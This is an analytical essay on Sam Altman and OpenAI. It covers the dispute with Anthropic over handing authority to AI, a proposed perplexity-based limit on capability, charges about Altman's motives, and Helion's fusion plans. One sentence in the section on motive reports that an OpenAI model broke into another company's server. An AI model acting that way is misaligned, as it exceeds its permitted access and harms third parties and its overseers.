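In early November Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future". Later that month the remark became part of a public dispute with Anthropic. On November 25, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

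People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars. Once a computer drives more safely than a person, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths, and they think the same could be true of medicine or disaster prevention. Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. She also reported that he thought people would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions.

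Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither he nor Altman named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that belief in a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, although not everyone there welcomed the prospect.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei wrote a longer reply the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate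 democratic processes". He had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

He then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

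Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task answers much of the charge, because a computer that drives a car has no political authority. The distinction is less helpful when the task is also part of governing. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward, perhaps on the basis of human values, and distribute resources to people accordingly. Distributing resources is a large part of what governments do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

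Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and OpenAI was trying to raise billions from private investors. Despite their quarrel, Altman and Amodei partly agree on the principle, since each says that democratic institutions should make the final decisions.

### The November proposal for limits

On November 30, five days after Amodei's reply, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

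Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the goals its makers intend, could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Much of the older worry about superintelligence was that it might have harmful goals. On Altman and Brockman's view, people need to limit the gap between AI's abilities and their own, as well as have good methods for shaping its goals.

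The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. AI companies agree on a way to measure how capable their models are.
2. They set a limit on how far models may exceed people.
3. Before a company passes the limit, it has to show that it has sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model does.
4. The limit can then rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

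Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. For each fragment in a sample, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

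perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a sample has only two fragments, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

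Text prediction can be a measure of intelligence because predicting well can require a good deal of understanding. Following a proof, for example, helps in predicting its last line. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

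Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips. A commentator at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

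On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to basing a limit on it.

He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss measures the model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code by rewarding good results. The software around the model can matter too. OpenAI's engineers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning score through such software alone, which would have left its perplexity unchanged.

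Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company might stay within a limit by testing its model on text unlike anything in its training data, which would make the model look less capable. Finally, he objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because they could use it to make a model more capable without counting towards the limit.

These objections weaken the case for using perplexity as the only measure more than the case for agreed limits. Pachocki had already conceded that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture the gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

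The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty. Faisal adds that they do not mention government, although Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation only hours earlier. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the whole statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

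That is too harsh if companies really do stop until they can show adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But that disadvantage is also the reason to doubt a voluntary scheme, since without enforcement a company that ignored the limits would gain an advantage over those that kept to them. Altman said the same month that a company's safety should not depend on its rivals, and he and Brockman now argue that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. The two statements are compatible, since a company can have a duty that rules would make easier to carry out.

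The proposal is also compatible with Altman's wish for far more data centres. OpenAI could stop at an agreed level of capability and still use new computing power to serve more people. But if a limit held for long, AI companies would have less reason to build enormous training sites.

### Access is different from control

When Altman talks about sharing AI, he sometimes means letting people use it and sometimes letting them decide what happens to it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has also proposed sharing the money, through a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI's economic growth. People could have any one of these three without the other two.

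| What people would share | Example | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a service | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Copies of a model | gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download | Mostly the person who downloads it |
| Financial gains | The proposed public wealth fund | The government |
| Control of the company | Choosing OpenAI Group's directors | The OpenAI Foundation |

A billion people can use ChatGPT, but they have no vote on what OpenAI trains next, what it charges or whom it refuses to serve. Downloadable models give people more independence, because the maker cannot take them back. OpenAI released two in 2025, but its most powerful models remain closed. Wheatley notes that Anthropic has released no downloadable models.

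Altman and Pachocki's essay of June 2026 opens with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, an example that shows the difference between using a technology and controlling it. Most American farms still had no electricity in the early 1930s, largely because private companies did not expect rural lines to be profitable. Many farmers eventually got it from cooperatives that they financed with federal loans, where each member had a vote. Customers of a private utility received the same electricity but had no vote in the company, and depended on state regulators to keep prices fair. Altman's plan for AI resembles the private utility, so it needs something like the regulator.

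His best answer is that people can control a company without owning it. Public regulators, for example, decide which drugs a company may sell, even though patients do not elect its directors. Wide access to AI could also strengthen this kind of control, because people who use AI every day have a better idea of what to demand from their representatives. They can also use it to start businesses or to challenge what powerful institutions tell them. Altman and Brockman add that competition gives people a choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

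OpenAI has suggested some forms of public control. In April 2026 it proposed, among other measures, audits of AI companies and reports of serious incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the proposals "a real improvement" on its earlier, vaguer documents, though he also criticised its executives' political spending, according to Fortune (2026). In September OpenAI called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop, and Altman urged countries at the UN Security Council to adopt common rules. But such control depends on laws that governments have mostly yet to pass, and Altman's position on regulation has shifted over the years.

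Competition may spread control of AI less widely than Altman hopes. Few companies can afford the data centres needed for the most advanced models, and the number will probably shrink if each generation needs much more computing power than the last. His case for building on a vast scale therefore weakens his case that competition will spread control.

Safety creates a similar difficulty. According to Mills, leading AI companies are developing models that some of their employees consider too powerful ever to release. OpenAI used an unreleased system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Altman says the company must be willing to hold back its strongest models until it can show that they are safe. Holding them back may well be responsible, but it also means that the more dangerous a model is, the fewer people have access to it, and those people work for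 the company that built it. Applying the safety rule before training as well as before release would narrow this gap in access, but OpenAI would still decide when its own evidence was good enough.

Altman's 2023 idea of passing control to all people would go further than regulation. OpenAI's current structure has nothing like it, since the public doesn't elect anyone to either board. Fortune reported that Altman discussed public ownership of AI with Senator Bernie Sanders in a private, hour-long meeting in June 2026. But the proposal he published in November includes no role for public owners.

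## What his critics and defenders say about his motives

Altman's critics make several different criticisms of him, often together. Some say he is insincere and tells people whatever helps him at the time. Others think he believes what he says, but that his beliefs have come to suit his interests. Still others think his sincerity hardly matters, because OpenAI's need for money and its growing power would push any chief executive in the same direction.

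Each charge needs its own evidence. Proof that Altman honestly expects AI to help cure cancer would count heavily against the charge that he is insincere. It would not weaken the charge that his beliefs are self-serving, which already assumes he is honest, and it would not sway the structural critics.

### Insincerity

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of language models, has argued since at least 2024 that people should not trust Altman. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus writes that Altman often tries to change the subject with hype when he is in trouble. His example is the policy proposals on superintelligence that OpenAI published in April 2026, just after a report that its finance chief had concerns about the company's economics. Marcus suspected that the proposals were a distraction.

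He presents this as a suspicion, and the timing supports it only weakly. OpenAI must have started work on the proposals well before that week. A company under so much scrutiny is also in some kind of trouble most of the time, so almost any announcement would coincide with some.

Marcus took his title from a stronger source, the *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people. A former OpenAI board member told them that Altman was "unconstrained by truth". In this person's view, he badly wants to be liked and has almost no concern for the consequences of deceiving people. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the internal memos they had seen contained no smoking gun, and their case rests on an accumulation of incidents. One contradictory promise may have an innocent explanation, but dozens are much less likely to, provided the stories don't all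 come from the same few people who fell out with him. The number of interviews makes it less likely that they do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, judged the article mostly fair, though written in a style that makes things look suspicious.

Altman does not deny the whole pattern. Farrow recounts in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that Altman attributed it to wanting to please people and to the dislike of conflict he also admitted after the firebombing. Altman said he had at least partly moved past it, but thought it had helped OpenAI grow because he could bring together people who wanted different things. One prominent investor, who had given him the benefit of the doubt after the board dismissed him, told the reporters that Altman had not really changed. Altman's explanation, if true, makes him less calculating, but it is little comfort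 to anyone who relied on one of the promises.

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, told The Intercept (2026) that the meaning of AGI changes with the audience. Altman describes it to consumers as a wonderful assistant and to Congress as something that will cure cancer and end poverty, while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system that could bring in $100 billion. These descriptions are compatible, since one very capable system could do all of that, but someone who heard only one of them would have a poor idea of what OpenAI was promising everyone else.

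Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a nonprofit, made the accusation in court. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports his claim that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had unjustly enriched themselves by straying from the nonprofit's purpose. He wanted $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to nonprofit status. At its strongest, his complaint is that OpenAI's leaders collected gifts by promising a charity, then used what those gifts had built to create a company worth more than $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, called this "stealing the charity", Local News Matters reported. Molo centred his closing argument on Altman's honesty and told the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants could not win.

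OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the attack on Altman's honesty as "character assassination", according to California Insider. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that one of the lawyers, Sarah Eddy, said there was no evidence that Musk had put conditions on his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to running the business as a nonprofit. Musk had also taken part in many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left the board. But the *New Yorker* reported that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took large pay cuts to join. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether Altman misled anyone. Mowshowitz thinks that Altman lies quite a lot, but finds his account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

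### Self-serving belief

Sue Yoon, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the *New Yorker* that Altman is "not this Machiavellian villain" but "too caught up in his own self-belief", as Futurism quotes her. On her account, he convinces himself of each new sales pitch as he makes it. The Verge's interviewer could not see how a man who so wants to be liked could be untroubled when people feel deceived. Yoon's account offers an explanation, because if Altman believes each promise while he is making it, he would not feel that he had lied.

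Hao has described how such beliefs might form. She told the climate news outlet Drilled that AI leaders "believe that they believe" they are acting out of goodness. A person who tells investors, employees and governments every day that AGI will save the world cannot easily keep doubting it in private, and gradually comes to believe it. Hao had expected a wider gap between what these people said in public and what they thought, but her reporting changed her mind. Some employees who had once told her that they didn't believe in AGI but liked the salary and the research budget later became complete believers.

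Her description of the staff is first-hand, but her view of Altman's own mind is more of an inference, because he refused to speak to her for the book, as she and her interviewer discuss in Hendrix (2025), *Decolonizing the Future*. The converted employees could also have had a better reason to change their minds. AI improved enormously over the same years, and a sceptic who watched that at close range might reasonably have been convinced. Their pay and the evidence both gave them reason to change their minds, so it is hard to tell which persuaded them.

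Self-serving belief is easier to recognise in a smaller case. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) describes a podcast on which the investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic for withholding Mythos, a model that was dangerously good at finding security flaws. Gerstner took this as a sign that AI companies need little regulation. His firm had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, which the host disclosed. Gerstner may have been sincere, but Wright drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because he did not want such decisions to depend on whoever happens to be running the company.

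Even if it suits Altman to believe that compute will make everyone better off, the belief can still be true. This charge is a reason to give his word less weight and to examine his arguments more closely, but it cannot show that the arguments are wrong.

### The structural charge

In October 2026 Altman told *Politico* that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the remark to his continuing disagreement with Anthropic over regulation. Kate Aronoff, a writer at *The New Republic*, replied to the remark in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026). She argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. On this view, even a hostile profile can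 help Altman, because it treats the future of AI as a question about him.

She has a good point about rules that outsiders enforce. A law that requires an independent laboratory to test every new model works much the same whatever the character of the company's chief executive. Character matters more when a rule depends on what the company reports about itself. OpenAI judges its own safety cases, for example, so the honesty of the people who write and approve them is a public concern until someone outside the company judges those cases.

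Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they take other people's resources, such as the writing and pictures used to train models, and pay some of their workers very little. Kenyan workers who classified violent and sexual text for OpenAI earned about $2 an hour. The companies also employ or fund most AI researchers, which gives them influence over what the public learns. And each claims to have a moral mission that an evil rival would betray. OpenAI first saw Google as that rival, while Silicon Valley now mostly names China.

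Sincerity matters little in this theory because the companies claim a moral mission. If every company honestly believes that only it can be trusted to build AGI, each has a reason to raise more money than the others, build faster and get there first, so the honest companies hurry as much as the dishonest ones. Hao thinks OpenAI started this race by presenting itself as the good alternative to Google and its laboratory DeepMind.

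Hao overstates her case in places. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* she says that OpenAI has become "more powerful than pretty much any nation state". Yet she told the Intercept that protests had blocked more than $60 billion worth of data centre projects, and local residents rarely defeat a nation state in a planning dispute. Her theory is also in some tension with her reporting. She describes how a few OpenAI employees sometimes changed the course of the technology on a personal judgement, and she notes that Altman was in charge for many of the company's choices. If incentives decided everything, those judgements would have made little difference. Her theory and reporting fit together better if the structure determines how much one person's character matters. A vain or careless executive does far more harm at a company with a billion users than at a small firm, so the remedy is to limit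 the power of the position.

The events of November 2023 are the best evidence for the structural view, though people can read them in more than one way. The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out when employees and investors wanted him back. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said soon afterwards that if the nonprofit board was "fundamentally powerless" over the company, exposing this was probably a good thing. But the staff were fighting for Altman in particular, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any chief executive would have served as well.

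### The defence

Altman has disclosed no shares in OpenAI. Brockman, who according to Molo invested no money, holds a stake that Molo valued at $30 billion. If Altman could have had a similar stake, he has passed up one of the largest fortunes in the world, which few people who were simply greedy would do. But he was already rich, and some of the companies he has invested in do business with OpenAI. The argument is also weaker against critics who think he wants power, because he can run OpenAI without owning any of it. Farrow and Marantz wrote that most of the people they interviewed saw in him "a relentless will to power".

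His defenders also say that nobody could build the most advanced AI on donations, and the figures support them. Gardizy estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs $50 billion, and Musk's $38 million would have paid for less than a thousandth of that. Musk took part in the early talks about a for-profit subsidiary, which suggests that he saw the problem too. If one accepts that OpenAI should be building such systems at all, the need for money is enough to explain its 2019 decision to take investment, without assuming bad motives.

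OpenAI's need for capital is a weaker defence of the removal of the profit caps in 2025, although SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a real financial reason for it. Mowshowitz accepts that the capped structure could not have lasted in practice, but objects that investors gave nothing in exchange for the uncapped profits. The need for capital explains why OpenAI had to offer investors something, but it does not show that the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

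OpenAI's 2018 charter explains why a charity with a worldwide mission should build the most powerful AI itself. It says that to be effective at addressing AGI's effect on society, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and advocacy would not be enough. There is sense in this. Governments and rivals pay more attention to the safety practices of a leading company than to those of a commentator, and a laboratory can only study the most capable models if it has them. But every competitor can make the same argument, and they do, which keeps the race Hao describes going. OpenAI recognised this danger in the charter and promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

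Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, has defended both Altman and the company's structure. In 2024 he and Larry Summers, then a fellow director, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman forthcoming in months of regular contact. Taylor supported Altman again in 2026, when some shareholders privately wondered whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a share listing and had Taylor in mind as his successor. Taylor said Altman was uniquely qualified for the company's next stage, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report.

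Altman's accusers have interests of their own. Musk founded a competing for-profit company, xAI, in 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the critical memos came from staff including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded AI companies. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Mira Murati, who testified that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review, now runs an AI company too. Wright suspects that insiders became more willing to criticise Altman as OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic and they grew less confident about their shares, though he calls this speculation.

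These interests are a reason to check the accusers' stories, especially the undocumented ones, but a poor reason to reject them. Murati risked prosecution for perjury if she lied, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, with a large stake in its success, when he compiled his memos. Anyone who dismisses Musk's testimony because he owns a rival company should also discount Altman's case for OpenAI, because Altman runs it.

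### What conduct can show about motive

An action is evidence of a motive only if a person with that motive would be more likely to do it than a person without. In the language of probability, for two possible motives A and B,

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(action | A) ÷ P(action | B),

where P(action | A) is the chance that someone with motive A would act that way. Take public spirit as A and self-interest as B, and suppose that a reader begins with even odds. If both kinds of executive would praise their own product 95 percent of the time, hearing the praise leaves the odds exactly where they were. Now suppose that the company shelves a finished model for safety reasons, and that a public-spirited executive would do this 60 percent of the time and a self-interested one 20 percent. The odds become three to one in favour of public spirit. The percentages are invented,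 but they show why a statement that costs the speaker something is more informative than one that pays.

Taylor's praise of Altman would normally count for little, because Taylor was chair of a company that hoped to sell shares. It counts for somewhat more because he was turning away support for his own promotion, although he may simply not have wanted the job.

Altman has also made some costly decisions. He told *Politico* that OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed an internal test of whether it behaves as its makers intend, according to Huxiu's condensed Chinese version of the interview. Holding it back probably cost OpenAI revenue. But one of OpenAI's models had broken into another company's server that summer, so a purely self-interested executive would also have worried about lawsuits and new laws. If that worry raises such an executive's chance of holding the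 model back from 20 to 40 percent, the odds against Altman being purely self-interested fall from 3:1 to 3:2.

He also said that he no longer gives money to political candidates. He loses some influence this way, but less than he might, because by Wright's account in April, Brockman had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many AI regulations. Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things" is harder to classify. It was bound to be unpopular, which suggests candour, but it was also part of an argument against licensing models a generation or two behind the best, and OpenAI would benefit if he won that argument.

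Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, suggests two more checks in response to people who think AI companies warn of catastrophe to raise their share prices or get competitors banned. The first is whether the leaders said the same thing before they had companies to promote, and the second is whether experts with nothing to gain agree with them. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10 percent or more.

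Altman's early warnings do fairly well on both checks. His 2015 post about superhuman AI came ten months before OpenAI was announced. But the warnings soon became useful to him. Mowshowitz points out that the promise to handle a dangerous technology responsibly was a key selling point when OpenAI was recruiting, and that Altman persuaded Musk to contribute by arguing that Google should not be the one to develop AI. Mowshowitz also thinks Altman began to play down the danger once that suited him better. Even so, he believes Altman was probably candid about it for longer than was good for business, though he says this is not obvious, because the warnings may have helped to keep employees.

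### The example of compute

Altman's calls for more compute are what all of his critics would expect from him, and his defenders too.

| If Altman is mainly moved by | he asks for more compute because | and one would also expect |
|---|---|---|
| Public spirit | he thinks it will cure diseases and make AI cheap | willingness to lose money or control for that end |
| Calculation | big plans attract investors | private doubts that he hides from the public |
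| Self-serving belief | he has come to believe his own pitch | honest forecasts that keep erring in his favour |
| The company's incentives | OpenAI must keep up with its rivals | much the same request from any successor |

The calls themselves therefore reveal almost nothing, and only the evidence around them can help. On private doubts, the record favours Altman. He reportedly used his largest figure, 250 GW, inside OpenAI and never announced it as a target. A man who was only putting on a show for investors would have had more reason to do the reverse. He has also said publicly that someone is going to lose a lot of money on AI, as Farrow reminded the Verge, which is an odd thing to tell people whose money you want. (He did not say that it would be OpenAI's investors.)

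The history of his opinion is more ambiguous. In 2022 Altman doubted that scale alone was the most likely route to AGI, but by 2024, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, he was arguing for scale. Larger models had improved, so he could have changed his mind honestly. But over the same period OpenAI came to depend on raising money for larger models, so the change fits self-serving belief equally well. Alexander's second check does not settle the matter, because the companies that agree with Altman about compute mostly sell AI or chips, and independent researchers such as Luccioni dispute that AI needs so much of it.

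Two pieces of evidence support the structural reading. Altman sent staff a message about competing with richer companies in the same week that he wrote publicly about cancer and tutoring. Friar's essay in July 2026 also took a more cautious tone, when OpenAI was preparing for a share listing and had cut its spending plans. Investors like to hear caution, though OpenAI may also have become more cautious through experience.

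A purer test would be whether Altman is as pleased when somebody else gets the compute, though even this would not show whether public spirit or ambition drives him. If he cared only about cures and tutors, a data centre owned by a rival or by the public should satisfy him as much as one of OpenAI's. His message to staff suggests it would not, but a sincere person who trusted OpenAI more than its competitors would feel the same way.

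Hao argues that the construction is "not technically necessary". She compares the giant models to rockets and smaller, specialised systems to bicycles, and says the smaller systems could deliver the benefits at far lower cost. If so, the companies must have another reason to build, which she says is the pursuit of money, land, energy and other resources. Small systems do work well for some tasks, such as forecasting the weather. But scale has made general models much more capable, so the companies have a technical reason to build as well as a commercial one. And even if Hao is right about the technology, Altman may simply be mistaken about it.

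OpenAI's record on its mission bears most directly on the charge of insincerity, because readers can use memos and sworn testimony to compare what Altman promised with what the company did. Whether he gains from OpenAI's energy deals matters more to the charge of self-serving belief, because it shows how strong a motive he has to believe what he says. Whether nuclear plants can be ready in time also matters to that charge, which predicts that he will be too hopeful about a technology he has invested in. The structural charge depends mainly on who pays for the data centres and power stations, and on whether those people had any say in building them.

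## Whether nuclear plants can supply the data centres in time

Most of OpenAI's planned spending on compute falls before 2030, and new nuclear plants will probably open too late to supply much of the electricity for it. In mid-2026 Helion was still trying to show that its machine could produce any electricity from fusion. Oklo uses fission, which is better proven, but it needs scarce fuel and has a difficult history with the US nuclear regulator.

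### How Helion's machine should work

Most designs for fusion plants rely on steam turbines, as fission plants do. Helion wants to skip the steam. Its machine runs in pulses, each of which lasts about a thousandth of a second. Helion's *Frequently asked questions* and Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describe the stages:

1. Capacitors, which store electricity and release it very quickly, send a current through magnets around a long tube.
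2. At each end of the tube the machine heats a puff of gas into plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons come loose from their nuclei. Each plasma forms a ring, rather like a spinning smoke ring, and currents inside the ring create a magnetic field that holds it together. Physicists call this a field-reversed configuration.
3. The magnets fire the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres per hour. The rings collide and merge in the middle of the tube, which heats them further.
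4. Stronger magnets squeeze the merged plasma until some of its nuclei fuse.
5. The energy from fusion makes the plasma expand and push back against the magnetic field. This drives a current through the coils and recharges the capacitors.

Helion compares the last stage to the brakes of an electric car, which recover energy as the car slows down. It expects to recover more than 95 percent of the energy, and the whole design depends on that number. Suppose each pulse starts with 100 units of energy. Without fusion, the machine would get 95 units back. To come out ahead, it needs a fusion yield *F* large enough that

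0.95 × (100 + *F*) > 100, so *F* > 5.3 units.

If the machine recovered 85 percent of the energy, *F* would have to exceed 17.6 units. If it recovered 40 percent, roughly the efficiency of a steam turbine, *F* would have to exceed 150. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* therefore argues that a plant could produce net electricity even if fusion released less energy than it took to heat the plasma. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery would be "a real advantage for Helion" if the company can make it work.

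The choice of fuel matters for the same reason. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. About four-fifths of the energy from that reaction is carried by neutrons, which have no electric charge and so don't push on the magnetic field. In the example above, *F* would have to rise from 5.3 units to about 26, because the coils could recover only a fifth of it. Deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, release most of their energy in charged particles, which push on the field.

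Helium-3 is extremely scarce, so Helion plans to make its own by fusing deuterium with deuterium. About half of those reactions produce helium-3 directly. The other half produce tritium, which decays into helium-3 with a half-life of 12.3 years, so only about 5 percent of a stock converts in a year. The mixture also needs a higher temperature, and Helion gives a range of 200 to 600 million degrees Celsius. The company intends to start with more tritium and reduce the amount as its machines improve.

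### What the prototypes have shown

Helion's results have improved considerably over seven prototypes. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), a review of research funded by a US government agency, describes a Helion machine that fired more than 900 times and reached a magnetic field of 8 tesla. The sixth prototype, Trenta, passed 10 tesla and about 100 million degrees. In February 2026 Helion announced that the seventh, Polaris, had reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium with tritium.

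Doubling the strength of the magnetic field lets it hold four times as much plasma pressure, which at a given temperature means four times the density. The fusion rate is proportional to the square of the density, so it rises sixteenfold.

None of Helion's prototypes had produced electricity from fusion by May 2026, when the company listed this step first among its remaining risks. Its measurements show that it efficiently recovers the energy it puts into the magnets. That is an achievement, but the important test is whether some of the returning energy came from fusion.

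Helion has also made that test easier to pass. It first said that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Its stated goal is now to "demonstrate electricity from fusion", as Alan Neuhauser reported for Axios in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). Polaris could meet the new goal by returning a small but measurable amount of fusion energy to its capacitors, even if the pulse used far more energy than it produced. Helion explains that the industry had never defined "net electricity" well. People draw the boundary in different places, some around the plasma and others around the whole plant, but Helion could have picked one and published the result.

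A power station would also have to fire pulses repeatedly. Trenta fired 10,000 high-power pulses in two years. At one pulse a second, a power station would fire that many in under three hours. At that rate, each pulse would have to yield 50 megajoules of surplus electricity to deliver the 50 megawatts Helion has promised Microsoft. That is as much energy as the capacitors of Polaris can store. At ten pulses a second, each would need to yield only 5 megajoules, but the machine's switches and coils would have to survive more than 300 million pulses a year.

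### What physicists doubt

The most serious doubt is whether the plasma can hold its heat long enough. John Slough, a physicist who co-founded Helion and left in 2018, told Scientific American that firing the plasma rings at each other so fast causes a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds them together. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replied that Slough relies on "dated" one-dimensional models, and that many instabilities have no time to grow in such a short pulse.

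Energy confinement time is, roughly, how long a plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. The machine in the 2019 review achieved 0.04 milliseconds at full compression. According to *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), a reactor of this type burning deuterium and helium-3 would need more than 10 milliseconds, over 250 times as long, if its peak field stayed below 25 tesla. Helion says it needs only hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds, and that its plasmas have lasted for more than one millisecond. But a plasma's lifetime doesn't establish its confinement time, because it can last for a millisecond while losing much of its heat.

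According to the same paper, most of the magnetic energy goes into the empty space around the plasma instead of heating it, which makes it harder to break even. If, to use an invented figure, only 20 of the 100 units in the earlier example reached the plasma, the machine would still lose 5 percent of all 100. Fusion would have to release more than a quarter of the plasma's own energy to make up for that loss. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as on the pessimistic side about every fusion company.

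Karl Lackner, of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany, and his colleagues dispute another assumption, that the plasma's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons. Helion's physics case, which Kirtley (2023) set out with his colleague Richard Milroy, relies on this. Electrons do not fuse, but hot ones take up part of the pressure that the magnets can hold, and they radiate energy away. Lackner's group calculated that ordinary collisions would spread the heat from the nuclei to the electrons and make the requirements "much more demanding". Helion answers that it can finish each pulse before the temperatures even out. This makes sense in principle, but Helion has to show that such a short pulse gives the plasma enough time to fuse.

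Slough also objects to Helion's fuel, deuterium and helium-3. He argued that deuterium and tritium would give an energy gain 250 times higher, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program*. He has since published his own reactor designs that use tritium, so he has a rival idea to defend, but he also spent decades working on the kind of plasma Helion uses.

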